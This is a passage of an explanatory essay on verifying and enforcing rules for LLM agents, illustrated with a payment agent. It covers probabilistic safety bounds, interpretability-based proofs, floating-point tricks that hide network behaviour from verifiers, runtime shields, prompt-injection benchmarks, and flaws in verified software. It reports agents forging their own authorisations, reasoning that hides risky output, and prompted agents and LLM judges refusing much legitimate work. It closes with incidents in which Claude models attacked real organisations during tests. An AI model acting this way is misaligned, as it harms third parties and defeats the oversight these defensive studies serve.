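Suppose the prompt contains an unapproved invoice. BEAVER finds complete responses in which the agent waits, with a total probability of 0.90, and others in which it pays, with a total of 0.04. The remaining 0.06 is unresolved, so the probability that the agent waits is between 0.90 and 0.96. Unlike an estimate from sampled responses, these bounds are not subject to sampling error.

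Wadhwa and colleagues tested how likely five language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters were to leak private email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text. They used 300 prompts per task, most of which included an instruction meant to provoke bad behaviour, and limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens. They classified a prompt as "safe" if the probability of an acceptable response was at least 90%, and as "risky" if it was lower. In the toxicity task, 142 prompts were safe for Qwen3-4B and 54 were risky, while the bounds on the probability were too wide to classify the other 104. For Llama-3.3-70B, one prompt was safe and 279 were risky. Each prompt took about two minutes to check.

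A "safe" verdict here is weak for a payment agent, because it allows an unapproved payment in one response out of ten. The company could require a much higher probability, but BEAVER would then have to resolve many more rare responses, and their number grows exponentially with response length. The bounds also apply only to one exact prompt, so BEAVER has to compute them again if a single invoice number changes.

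To generalise, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random from a larger set and calculate a confidence interval. They conclude with 95% confidence that, for each of the five language models, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy set are risky. The result for each sampled prompt is a proof, but the conclusion about the whole set is a statistical certificate, which has a small chance of being wrong and holds only for prompts drawn in the same way.

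That last condition is a serious one for norms. If the company tests its agent on 300 randomly chosen invoices and sees no unapproved payment, it can be 95% confident that the agent makes unapproved payments on fewer than 1% of such invoices. With 10,000 invoices a year, that still allows nearly a hundred unapproved payments. The bound also doesn't cover invoices from a fraudster, who looks for ones the agent will pay without approval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many published estimates of rare behaviour have no guarantee of accuracy, not even a statistical one.

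The same method can check whether a language model's written chain of reasoning reliably predicts what the model then does. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains from two reasoning models that contained a secure draft of the code. The final answer was still provably risky after 22% of these chains for one model and 49% for the other. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

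### Proofs built on explanations

A proof can be much shorter if it uses an explanation of how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such explanations by studying a network's internal calculations. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses them in proofs about small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that pick the largest number in a short list. A brute-force proof has to run the network on every possible list, which takes about 17 million runs for lists of four numbers below 64. A proof that uses an explanation of how the network finds the largest number can cover many lists at once.

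Gross et al. proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the networks worked, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks was that small, unexplained errors accumulated.

*BlockCert* (2025), a later project, illustrates this obstacle. It replaces parts of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, with simpler approximations and includes a machine-checked theorem that bounds the total error. If no part of the network can amplify an error, the total is at most the sum of the errors in the individual parts. But if each of twenty later parts can double an error, a small error at the start can grow a millionfold. The theorem is sound, but the project measured the errors on sample prompts and assumed the limits on amplification, so the bound isn't guaranteed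 to hold for all inputs.

Another approach changes the network to fit the explanation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works with a network of GPT-2's size and replaces one mechanism, which handles quotation marks, with a short symbolic program. It then proves that, on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, the resulting circuit has several properties, including equivalence to a reference program. This doesn't verify the original GPT-2, but it suggests a way to build networks with at least some parts simple enough to prove things about.

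An explanation that looks right on ordinary inputs may also be too fragile to prove. Earlier researchers identified two components of GPT-2-small that detect repeated tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* confirms this on unaltered inputs, but it could certify for only 1 of 60 inputs that both components keep working under tiny changes to the input.

### The network on paper and the network in use

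Nearly all these proofs treat a network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so they round after each operation and the result can depend on the order of the operations. For example, in a common 64-bit format, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the format can't store 2⁵³ + 1, but calculating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

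*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a deployed program's output can lie outside bounds that correctly contain the exact result. Many verifiers widen their bounds to account for rounding, but this only ensures that the bounds contain the exact result, which the deployed program doesn't compute. Verifying with perfect precision wouldn't help, because the verifier would still be analysing a different function from the one that runs.

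To show that this matters, they altered networks that recognise handwritten digits so that their behaviour depends on details of how the computer does arithmetic. One network got 98.11% of test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another got 0.11% right when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten, with the same graphics processor and software in both cases.

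They then ran eight verifiers on four such networks, using 100 images. A verifier passed if it never declared the network robust:

| Verifiers | Behaviour depends on precision | Depends on order, easy case | Depends on order, harder case | Depends on order, hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

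No verifier passed all four tests. Szász and colleagues attribute the passes in the harder case to luck, because those verifiers' methods don't guarantee them. The hardest case is more debatable, because the hidden behaviour never appeared in the eight computing environments they tried. A verifier that missed it would have been right about all eight. They argue that missing it should still count as a failure, because a buyer rarely knows every order of operations that a complicated system might use.

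The altered networks were built deliberately. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the outputs very slightly, so a proof with a comfortable margin is likely to still hold. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues had to deal with some counterexamples so close to the boundary that their validity depends on the software running the network. A company that receives a network and its proof from a supplier it doesn't trust has more reason to worry, since the supplier could hide harmful behaviour that a sound verifier would miss.

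Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network under strict conditions, though they don't offer a verifier that solves the problem. The computer must always perform the operations in the same order, and the verifier must follow that order with the same precision and rounding. A company could meet these conditions for a small classifier on its own hardware, but would have a hard time doing so for a language model rented from a provider, who may change the hardware, software or batch size at any time.

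## Enforcing norms while the agent runs

A company that rents a language model can prove very little about the network, but it can control what happens to the network's output. The payment agent affects the bank account only through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send £400 to this supplier". A shield can check each request before a tool carries it out. The company then needs a proof only about the shield, just as it would for the gatekeeper program that holds the bank credentials.

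### From a tool call to a verdict

Shields for language-model agents differ in detail, but most work in four steps:

1. **Extract the event.** The shield intercepts a proposed tool call and reads the tool's name and arguments. It also records tool results and messages, such as the approver's answer.
2. **Map the event to atoms.** Atoms are the elementary statements from which formulas are built up. A call to the transfer tool for invoice 17 makes *pay(17)* true.
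3. **Check the formulas.** The shield adds the proposed call to the trace and tests whether the result breaks a rule.
4. **Respond.** The shield allows the call or blocks it. After blocking a call, it usually tells the language model why, so that the model can try something else.

Suppose the rule is that the agent may pay an invoice only if the approver has already consented to that invoice. A short run might go like this:

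| Event | Atom | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The approver consents to invoice 17 | approved(17) | Recorded |
| The agent tries to pay invoice 17 | pay(17) | Allowed |
| The agent tries to pay invoice 18 | pay(18) | Blocked, with the reason "invoice 18 has no approval" |
| The agent asks for consent to invoice 18 | requested(18) | Allowed |
| The agent tries to refund £400 to a new account | None | Allowed |

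The last row is a mistake in the mapping, which doesn't count refunds as payments.

There are several ways to do the third step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) translates each formula into a finite automaton, whose current state summarises everything in the trace that matters to the formula. For one invoice, the approval rule needs only the states *not approved*, *approved* and *violated*. In one of the paper's tests, checking each call took about 0.16 milliseconds. *VIGIL* (2026) instead sends one query per decision to an automatic solver. This works because a recorded trace is finite, so a prohibition can be expanded into a formula without quantifiers.

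Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, intervenes while the language model is still writing a tool call. If the company has the model's weights, Agent-C can discard only the faulty part of the call and generate it again. With a commercial model, it has to send the whole prompt again. In one test, a simulated customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account, although the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original card or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, even though its instructions contained the policy. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

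### What one can prove about a shield

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* proves that if a trace is compliant and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace with that call added is also compliant. This follows because Agent-C returns a call only after the solver has confirmed that the extended trace is compliant. If the solver finds a violation or runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call.

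An empty trace breaks no prohibition, and the theorem applies again after every call, so it covers runs of any length. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes runtime monitors as practical but limited to guarantees about one step or a short horizon. This understates what they can guarantee about prohibitions, but it is fair for other goals, because a shield that checks one call at a time doesn't determine whether the agent will still be able to finish its task.

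In the theorem, a trace is compliant if *some* continuation of it satisfies the specification. If the payment agent must log every payment after making it, a trace with an unlogged payment is still compliant, because a log entry could follow. The continuation only has to be logically possible, so the trace remains compliant even if the logging tool is broken.

The theorem also rests on assumptions about the agent's surroundings:

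- **The shield reads the true state.** Agent-C can look up facts such as who owns an order, using functions that the tools' developers supply. If such a function returns a wrong answer, the check uses it.
- **Nothing else changes that state.** For example, the approver must not withdraw consent between the check and the transfer.
- **The trace records what happened.** For rules that require a user's confirmation, the experiments added a tool called *action_confirmed*, which writes the confirmation into the trace. If the language model can call this tool whenever it likes, it can record a confirmation that nobody gave, and the trace remains compliant.

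A shield can also enforce its rules perfectly even though the rules, taken together, don't do what the company wanted. *Tether* (2026) addresses this by proving properties of the rules themselves. Its test policy has 24 rules along with many lists of permitted items and exemptions, so a gap is easy to miss. Whoever writes a policy chooses a requirement, and Tether states as a theorem that no sequence of actions the policy allows can violate that requirement. A language model then tries to prove the theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, or to find a counterexample. Lean checks every step of any proof the model writes.

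For example, the payment agent's policy might exempt payments below £50 from approval. The company wants to be sure that the agent can't pay out more than £50 a day without approval. A proof would have to show that this holds before the first payment and that every permitted action preserves it. The second part fails, because the agent can make two payments of £30 on the same day. The company would then know to add a daily limit to the policy.

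### Why blocking can't enforce every norm

A shield that only blocks actions can enforce prohibitions but not duties to act eventually. Fred Schneider published this result about execution monitors in 2000, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the theory to agents that use tools. A monitor always works from a finite trace, so it is justified in stopping a run only if the trace so far already breaks the rule, whatever happens next. A payment without consent is one such violation, because later consent doesn't undo it.

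A monitor that enforces norms by stopping the run can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce a duty to pay every approved invoice eventually, because an unfinished trace never violates that duty. The agent could still pay later, so the monitor never has grounds to stop the run, and stopping it would only ensure that the invoice stays unpaid.

Deadlines solve only part of this problem. They let a monitor detect a breach, but the shield can't prevent one by blocking actions, because it can't stop time from passing. *What Can Be Enforced?* credits Basin and co-authors with the relevant distinction between actions a monitor can control and actions it can only observe.

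A shield can enforce more when a deadline is measured in the agent's own actions. Xiao and colleagues' system supports rules of the form "after this event, the agent's next action must be that one". Once the event has happened, the shield tells the language model which action to take and rejects every other call. The agent can't avoid the duty by doing something else, but it can end the session. For duties without a deadline, the system reminds the agent of anything outstanding at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent doesn't respond. Agent-C similarly marks a session as ending in error if duties may be outstanding. In both cases, the company learns about the failure, but the action remains undone.

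Turning the duty into a prohibition is often better. Instead of requiring a log entry after each payment, the company can forbid payment until the entry exists. More powerful monitors can also delay an action, so the agent could request the payment first and the shield would send it once the log entry arrived. Some duties are simple enough for the shield to perform itself, such as filing a standard incident report. None of these methods works for a duty that requires the language model's judgement, such as explaining honestly to the approver why an invoice looks doubtful.

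### Do shielded agents still get their work done?

Since a shield that blocks everything satisfies every prohibition, an experiment has to measure task success as well as compliance. Agent-C's tests used customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. The retail part has 115 ordinary tasks, to which the researchers added 17 in which the customer wants something forbidden. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, the results were:

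| Measure | No shield | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks without a policy violation | 93.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary tasks completed without a violation | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Forbidden requests handled without a violation | 23.5% | 100% |
| Forbidden requests in which the customer's harmful goal was achieved | 29.4% | 0% |

The 100% figures follow from the theorem, so they mainly confirm that the program works as designed. The increase in completed tasks is more interesting. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, and a blocked call gives the agent a second chance to do so. The shield also slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller language model, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without any shield.

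Xiao and colleagues compared their shield with two cheaper-looking alternatives, putting the rules in the prompt and having a second language model judge every call. They used 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Method | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 32% | 91% |
| Rules in the prompt | 94% | 64% |
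| Second language model as judge | 98% | 24% |
| Xiao and colleagues' shield | 98% | 90% |

The prompted agent and the judge were nearly as safe as the shield, but they achieved this by refusing a lot of legitimate work. The gap in completed work grew with the number of rules. On tasks with ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed 18% of what it was allowed to do, while the shielded agent completed all of it.

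A poor response to violations can make an agent worse. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven language models procedures to follow with artificial arithmetic tools. They ran each model 360 times per setting and scored compliance as the weighted share of constraints it satisfied. In the "block and warn" setting, the shield blocks a call that violates a constraint once but allows it if the agent repeats it. In the stricter setting, the shield ends the run after repeated violations of the same constraint.

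| Language model | No enforcement | Block and warn | End the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings helped five of the seven. Ending the run gave the lowest score for three of them, because a stopped agent can't complete the steps still required of it. Elkoussy and Perez also point out that stopping halfway can itself cause harm. If a payment agent is stopped after paying an invoice but before marking it as paid, the company may pay it twice.

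Accurate answers also didn't guarantee compliance in this study. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but scored only 0.735 on compliance, while Qwen3-Next-80B got 43% right and scored 0.874. A company therefore can't infer from good results that its agent followed the procedure.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) measured how enforcing rules affected an agent's task performance in a simulation of medical evacuations. The agent had to get a casualty's record to a treatment facility quickly, but the rules allowed only certain facilities to receive it, and only with authority. The experiment used a scripted planner that didn't know these rules, to isolate the effect of the shield. Over 400 episodes, the planner broke the rules in 77.0% without the shield and in none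 with it, but deliveries fell from 100% to 85%.

The shield refused at least one call in 308 episodes, and the planner went on to make a permitted delivery in 80.5% of them. In the other 60, it couldn't reach any permitted facility, so failure was the right outcome. This recovery rate probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had programmed the planner to respond sensibly to each kind of refusal. They also tested a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 12 episodes per condition. With a malicious instruction planted, the agent reached a forbidden state in six episodes without the shield and in none with it. Twelve episodes are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the shield works on calls that a language model writes. Even without an attack, the shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode.

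### Replaying recorded attacks

All these tests used rules written for the task at hand. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) instead tested five generic rules. Each requires approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting something, sending money or sharing data. They checked the rules on recorded runs from two public benchmarks, without running any agent. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in harm. In AgentDojo, text is planted in emails and other tool results to steer the agent, which was GPT-4o in these recordings.

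| Recorded runs | Share in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 29.3% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks, banking only | 97.4% |
| Benign AgentDojo runs, banking only | 79.2% |

A shield with these rules would interrupt four out of five benign banking runs, which looks far too high for a payment agent. (There were only 24 such runs, so the exact figure is uncertain.) The rate is this high largely because, in the AgentDojo recordings, the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so no one can approve anything later. The rule "No payment without approval" therefore blocks every payment, and the rules detect risky types of action without using the history at all.

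Approvals do appear when the benchmark gives the user a chance to reply. Kekatos and colleagues looked at 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, where the rules require the agent to ask before changing anything, and found explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of them. They didn't measure detection there because those runs contain no labelled attacks.

A more specific rule also reduces false alarms. When the banking rule flagged only transfers to payees that hadn't appeared in the account's earlier data, the share of benign runs flagged fell from 44.0% to 24.0%. The share of successful attacks flagged fell less, from 79.2% to 70.0%. These figures are lower than those for all five rules together because they cover only one rule.

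Xiao and colleagues got much better results using recordings of 22 language models on the AgentDojo benchmark. Their shield would have cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% while wrongly blocking 0.8% of useful work. However, they took each task's list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solution. A company rarely knows in advance exactly whom its agent should pay, although an approved invoice can supply some of that information.

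Replays also can't show what an agent would do after a refusal. It might find a permitted way to finish the task, or another way to do harm.

### The guarantee covers recorded events

The replay study used a monitor called MonPoly and then repeated the STAC check with VeriMon, whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness. VeriMon flagged the same 347 of the 483 chains. This is good evidence that MonPoly evaluated the formulas correctly, but it doesn't show that the events given to both monitors were right.

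In the AgentDojo part of the study, Kekatos and colleagues initially misclassified some tool calls. They recognised approvals by looking for certain strings in tool names, including "ack" for "acknowledge". Because "Slack" also contains "ack", inviting a user to the messaging service counted as an approval and switched off the rules for the rest of the run. Another pattern treated looking up past transactions as a financial action. Before they corrected these errors, the rules appeared to catch 61.6% of successful attacks instead of 70.1%, and to fire on 31.7% of benign runs instead of 29.3%. A verified monitor using the same patterns would have given the same wrong results.

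The shield also needs *complete mediation*, which means every route to a controlled effect passes through the check. In their simulation study, Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could put a patient's record somewhere without triggering the rule about where records may go. They discovered each one by a different accident, then wrote a test that tries every such tool on a forbidden destination. They conclude that the rules alone can't ensure complete enforcement, because it also depends on the set of tools. For the payment agent, somebody has to list every way that money can leave, including refunds, standing orders and changes to a supplier's bank details.

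The same study found that the agent could grant itself the authority it needed. The rule required an authorisation and the trace contained one, so the temporal check passed. The researchers fixed this by recording who issued each authorisation and ignoring any from the agent. Agent-C's *action_confirmed* tool would need a similar safeguard.

Records can be tampered with too. A shield that relies on history depends on that history being genuine. If a forged "yes" enters the trace as a genuine one, it satisfies the formula, just as it did in the model with a forging channel. Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. In the replay study, a rule that accepted records too easily and a hardened version of it gave identical results on clean data, and differed only when the researchers tampered with the records. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend recording twelve facts about each event,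 among them the time, who acted, which approval the action relies on and how far to trust the source. Xiao and colleagues instead assume that the surrounding software reports events faithfully.

### Any network, and any motive

A shield's main attraction is that it needs no access to the network's internals. A company can use one with a rented language model and keep it when the supplier changes the model. Xiao and colleagues tested this by moving the same rules to a weaker language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked fell from 94% to 45% when the rules were in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with the shield. The shielded agent completed fewer permitted tasks, 68% instead of 90%, because a shield can't make a weak agent more capable.

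Because a shield is independent of the network, it also gives no information about why an agent acts. It does not prevent harm through permitted actions either. Of the AgentDojo attacks that Xiao and colleagues' shield missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these distracted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the text of its reply.

Rules about content can close some of this gap. On R-Judge, a set of 571 records of safe and unsafe agent behaviour, the five generic rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as leaked private information or dangerous advice, which don't show up in the order of tool calls. Xiao and colleagues caught 87% of the unsafe records with rules based on the benchmark's own list of risks, but this depended on knowing which risks to look for.

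The log of blocked calls provides some evidence about the agent. If the payment agent tried forty times in a week to pay without consent, the company should probably replace it, even though no money was lost. But an agent that gets consent by misdescribing invoices would have no blocked calls in its log.

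## Carrying the verdict over to the deployed system

A proof about a shield, like a "true" from MCMAS, is a statement about a model. The company also needs the result to hold for the payment agent that runs on a server and sends instructions to a real bank. There is an exact condition under which a result carries over, but it works only for some kinds of norms.

### When a result transfers

Suppose every run of the deployed system matches some run of the model, and matching runs agree on the facts in the formula, such as *paid* and *approved*. Then if the formula holds on every run of the model, it also holds on every run of the deployed system. If a run of the deployed system violated the formula, the matching run of the model would violate it too, which the proof rules out.

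Nobody can compare infinitely many runs one by one, so engineers compare single steps. They pair each state of the deployed system with a state of the model and show three things:

1. Every starting state of the deployed system has a starting state of the model as its partner.
2. Partners agree on the facts in the formula.
3. Whenever the deployed system can move to a new state, the model can move from the partner of the old state to a partner of the new one.

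It follows, step by step, that every run has a match. Logicians call such a pairing a simulation.

The model may have runs that the deployed system lacks. These extra runs are harmless when the verified claim is a prohibition, but they can be harmful for some other claims. Consider a model with two states, *running* and *stopped*. The agent starts in *running* and stays there unless the operator presses a switch, which moves it to *stopped* permanently. In the deployed system, nobody has installed the switch, so the agent keeps running. The model also allows this run, because the operator might never press the switch, so the condition holds. Suppose also that the agent makes no unapproved payment in either state, and that the two states look the same to an outsider.

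| Claim about the starting state | In the model | In the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays without approval | True | True |
| Some run leads to *stopped* | True | False |
| The operator can stop the agent | True | False |
| The outsider does not know that the agent is running | True | False |

The last claim fails because the deployed system has only one reachable state, so the outsider knows, in the sense of the operator K, that the agent is in that state.

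Permissions that require one compliant run fail to transfer for the same reason as the second claim. A claim about the operator's abilities transfers only if the model gives the agent every move it really has and gives the operator no move they lack. If the model includes extra moves for both, proving that the operator can switch off the agent in the model does not show that they can do so in the deployed system.

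Positive claims of knowledge do transfer, as long as the real agent can tell apart everything that the modelled agent can. With fewer reachable states, the agent has fewer possibilities to exclude. Claims of ignorance can fail in a second way, because a real observer may see more than the modelled one. For example, there is a proof that the operating-system kernel seL4 keeps programs from learning each other's secrets. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so a program that measures how long operations take might still learn something.

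Duties with deadlines transfer like prohibitions, but only if a step means the same thing in the model and the deployed system. Kekatos and colleagues point out that one tool call can make several facts true at once. If a monitor records each fact as a separate step, "within five steps" no longer means "within five tool calls", and no error message appears. A duty to act eventually, with no deadline, needs more, because the real channel has to satisfy the model's fairness assumption and the real system has to keep running, which a server crash would prevent.

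### Why language models make the condition hard to meet

A language model usually gives some probability to almost any text, so a description that includes every possible run must allow almost any output. A narrower description, such as "after a refusal, the agent asks the approver again", may fit thousands of recorded runs and still leave out a run that costs the company money.

The network also changes. In the military settings that Kekatos and colleagues study, language models arrive as purchased parts that the vendor updates on its own schedule, and the buyer can't retrain them. A proof about a gatekeeper largely avoids this problem, because its model can let the language model request anything at any time. The two kinds of model react very differently to change:

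| Change | Model that predicts the language model's requests | Model that allows any request |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or a new prompt | Needs a new comparison | Still covers the system |
| A new tool | Needs a new comparison | Still covers the system unless the tool opens another route to the money |
| A new fellow agent | Needs a new comparison | Still covers the system unless that agent can pay or approve |

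Tools and other agents are the remaining difficulty, and an agent can change its own surroundings during a run. In one of Kekatos and colleagues' scenarios, a patient's record leaves the area where it is legally allowed because someone opened a data feed to a partner two steps earlier. A fixed list of connections would not have included the new route.

The second step of the pairing, agreement on facts, can also fail. In another of their scenarios, an evacuation aircraft flies under a protective medical marking and may carry only medical loads. The agent amends the manifest so that the free text mentions ammunition but the cargo field still reads "cargo". If a monitor reads only the cargo field, it pairs this flight with a lawful one in the model. The payment agent's monitor could make the same mistake if it read an invoice's category and ignored its description.

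### Three distributed systems with proofs

Conventional software has had machine-checked proofs for long enough to show where they fail in use. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research systems that keep copies of data on several servers, and each came with a proof. They found 16 bugs:

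| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi cut off its old saved copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, IronFleet's tools could accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar client repeated the condition of the "if" statement around it, so it could never fail |
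| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The proofs are the reason Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol-level bugs in the verified systems. Protocols that keep servers in agreement are notoriously hard to get right, and the researchers found many such bugs in the records of mature systems without proofs. The 16 bugs they found in the verified systems were mostly where verified code meets unverified code, in components that typically have only a few hundred lines.

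Several of them are failures of the transfer condition. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so the real network had runs that the model lacked. When an old update arrived twice, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. A user could then read the reply to a request without being able to see the request.

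Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, which no safety property forbids. One crash occurred in code generated from the verified part of Verdi. It happened when a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, and another server ran out of a type of working memory that the proof didn't cover.

The IronFleet specification did not require protection against duplicate requests. Fonseca and colleagues removed this protection from the program by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider the protection part of the property they had proved. They then added a comment to the code to make that clear. If the specification for the payment agent's gatekeeper had the same gap, a duplicated request could pay a supplier twice while *always (pay → approved)* stayed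 true.

Testing found these problems, and it can find similar ones with little effort because it needs to cover only the boundaries of what was proved. The study's test kit detects 13 of the 16 problems. One of its tools uses mutation testing, which disables parts of the program and reruns the proof. The sample is small, at three research prototypes. The study also concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may understate bugs elsewhere.

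### A compiler that resisted six years of computing time

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, so if the compiler is faulty, anything proved about the original program may not hold for those instructions. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one output differed from the others, the compiler behind it was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning at some point.

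CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, has also had bugs. An early version mistranslated a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, so the test came out false. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which the proof did not cover, and CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of it. Another bug was in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce instructions that don't exist. The assembler, which runs next, rejected them, as the developers had assumed it would.

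Csmith found bugs in the middle stage of every other compiler, where code is rearranged to run faster, but none in that stage of CompCert. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time on the search, and by early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong code.

*Trust, But Verify*, a later blog post by one of Csmith's creators, includes a reply to Regehr that mentions further bugs found in CompCert 2.0 and 2.1. Support for larger whole numbers had added many new cases, and in some of them the compiler stopped with an internal error. These errors are a nuisance, but they don't result in a wrong program.

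### Two proofs that did not fit together

WPA2 has protected most Wi-Fi connections over the past two decades. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router agree on a fresh key by exchanging four messages, called a handshake. They then encrypt their traffic with that key and a counter, which must never repeat a value under the same key. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and, separately, that the encryption is secure. In more than ten years, nobody had found an attack other than password guessing.

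The attack that Vanhoef and Piessens published in 2017 uses the protocol's own remedy for lost messages:

1. The router sends the third message, and the laptop installs the key and sets its counter to 0.
2. The attacker blocks the laptop's confirmation.
3. The router assumes that its message got lost and sends it again.
4. The laptop installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to 0.
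5. The laptop encrypts new data with counter values it has already used, which allows the attacker to decrypt messages.

The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about the handshake remains true. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* finds that models open to this attack violate none of the security properties in the Wi-Fi standard, so the standard's list of properties was incomplete. The encryption proof assumed a counter that never repeats, but no theorem about the handshake guaranteed this. Anyone who combines two proofs has to check that each assumption of one is a conclusion of the other, or test it separately.

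Vanhoef and Piessens argued only informally for their first countermeasures, and in 2018 they found variants of the attack that bypassed both these and the slightly different fix in the standard. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) then built the first formal model detailed enough to contain the attacks. Their model includes the resending of messages and a power-saving mode that looks irrelevant to security, and it allows the attacker to exploit a repeated counter. The known attacks appear in the model when it has no countermeasures. Cremers and colleagues prove that, with certain later countermeasures, the keys stay secret and the handshake still confirms who is taking part. This is good evidence for formal methods, but the modellers knew what to include because the attack had been discovered three years earlier.

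### An operating-system kernel with a list of assumptions

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Its proofs run from an abstract specification down to the binary code that the processor executes. They deliver a lot. The seL4 website points out that the main theorem rules out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

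The seL4 project also publishes a list of what it assumes is correct: hand-written assembly code, the code that starts the machine, the interface to the hardware, the hardware itself, and devices that access memory directly. *What the Proofs Assume* describes specific faults that could still occur, including in the handling of caches, and says that people have reviewed these parts by hand. Some assumptions can be removed. For example, a tool now verifies the compiled code on some processors, so users no longer have to trust the compiler there.

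A buyer still has to check that the proof covers their own version. Not every property holds on every platform and configuration, and the seL4 project warns that users may expect behaviour that no proved property captures. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk about seL4, Andronick calls "verified" an overloaded term. Some vendors use it for a proof that a program never divides by zero, and others for a proof that everything the program can do matches its specification.

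### A simulation that was connected to the internet

In 2026 several AI systems acted in an environment that the environment's builders had described wrongly. No formal proof was involved, but verifiers often make the kind of assumption that turned out to be false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident and examined the first three in depth.

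All four happened in exercises built by one outside partner, in which the language model had to find a secret on a fictional target machine. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the language model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
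- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but took it to be part of the exercise.
- An internal research model entered other organisations' accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the attack continued in most cases.
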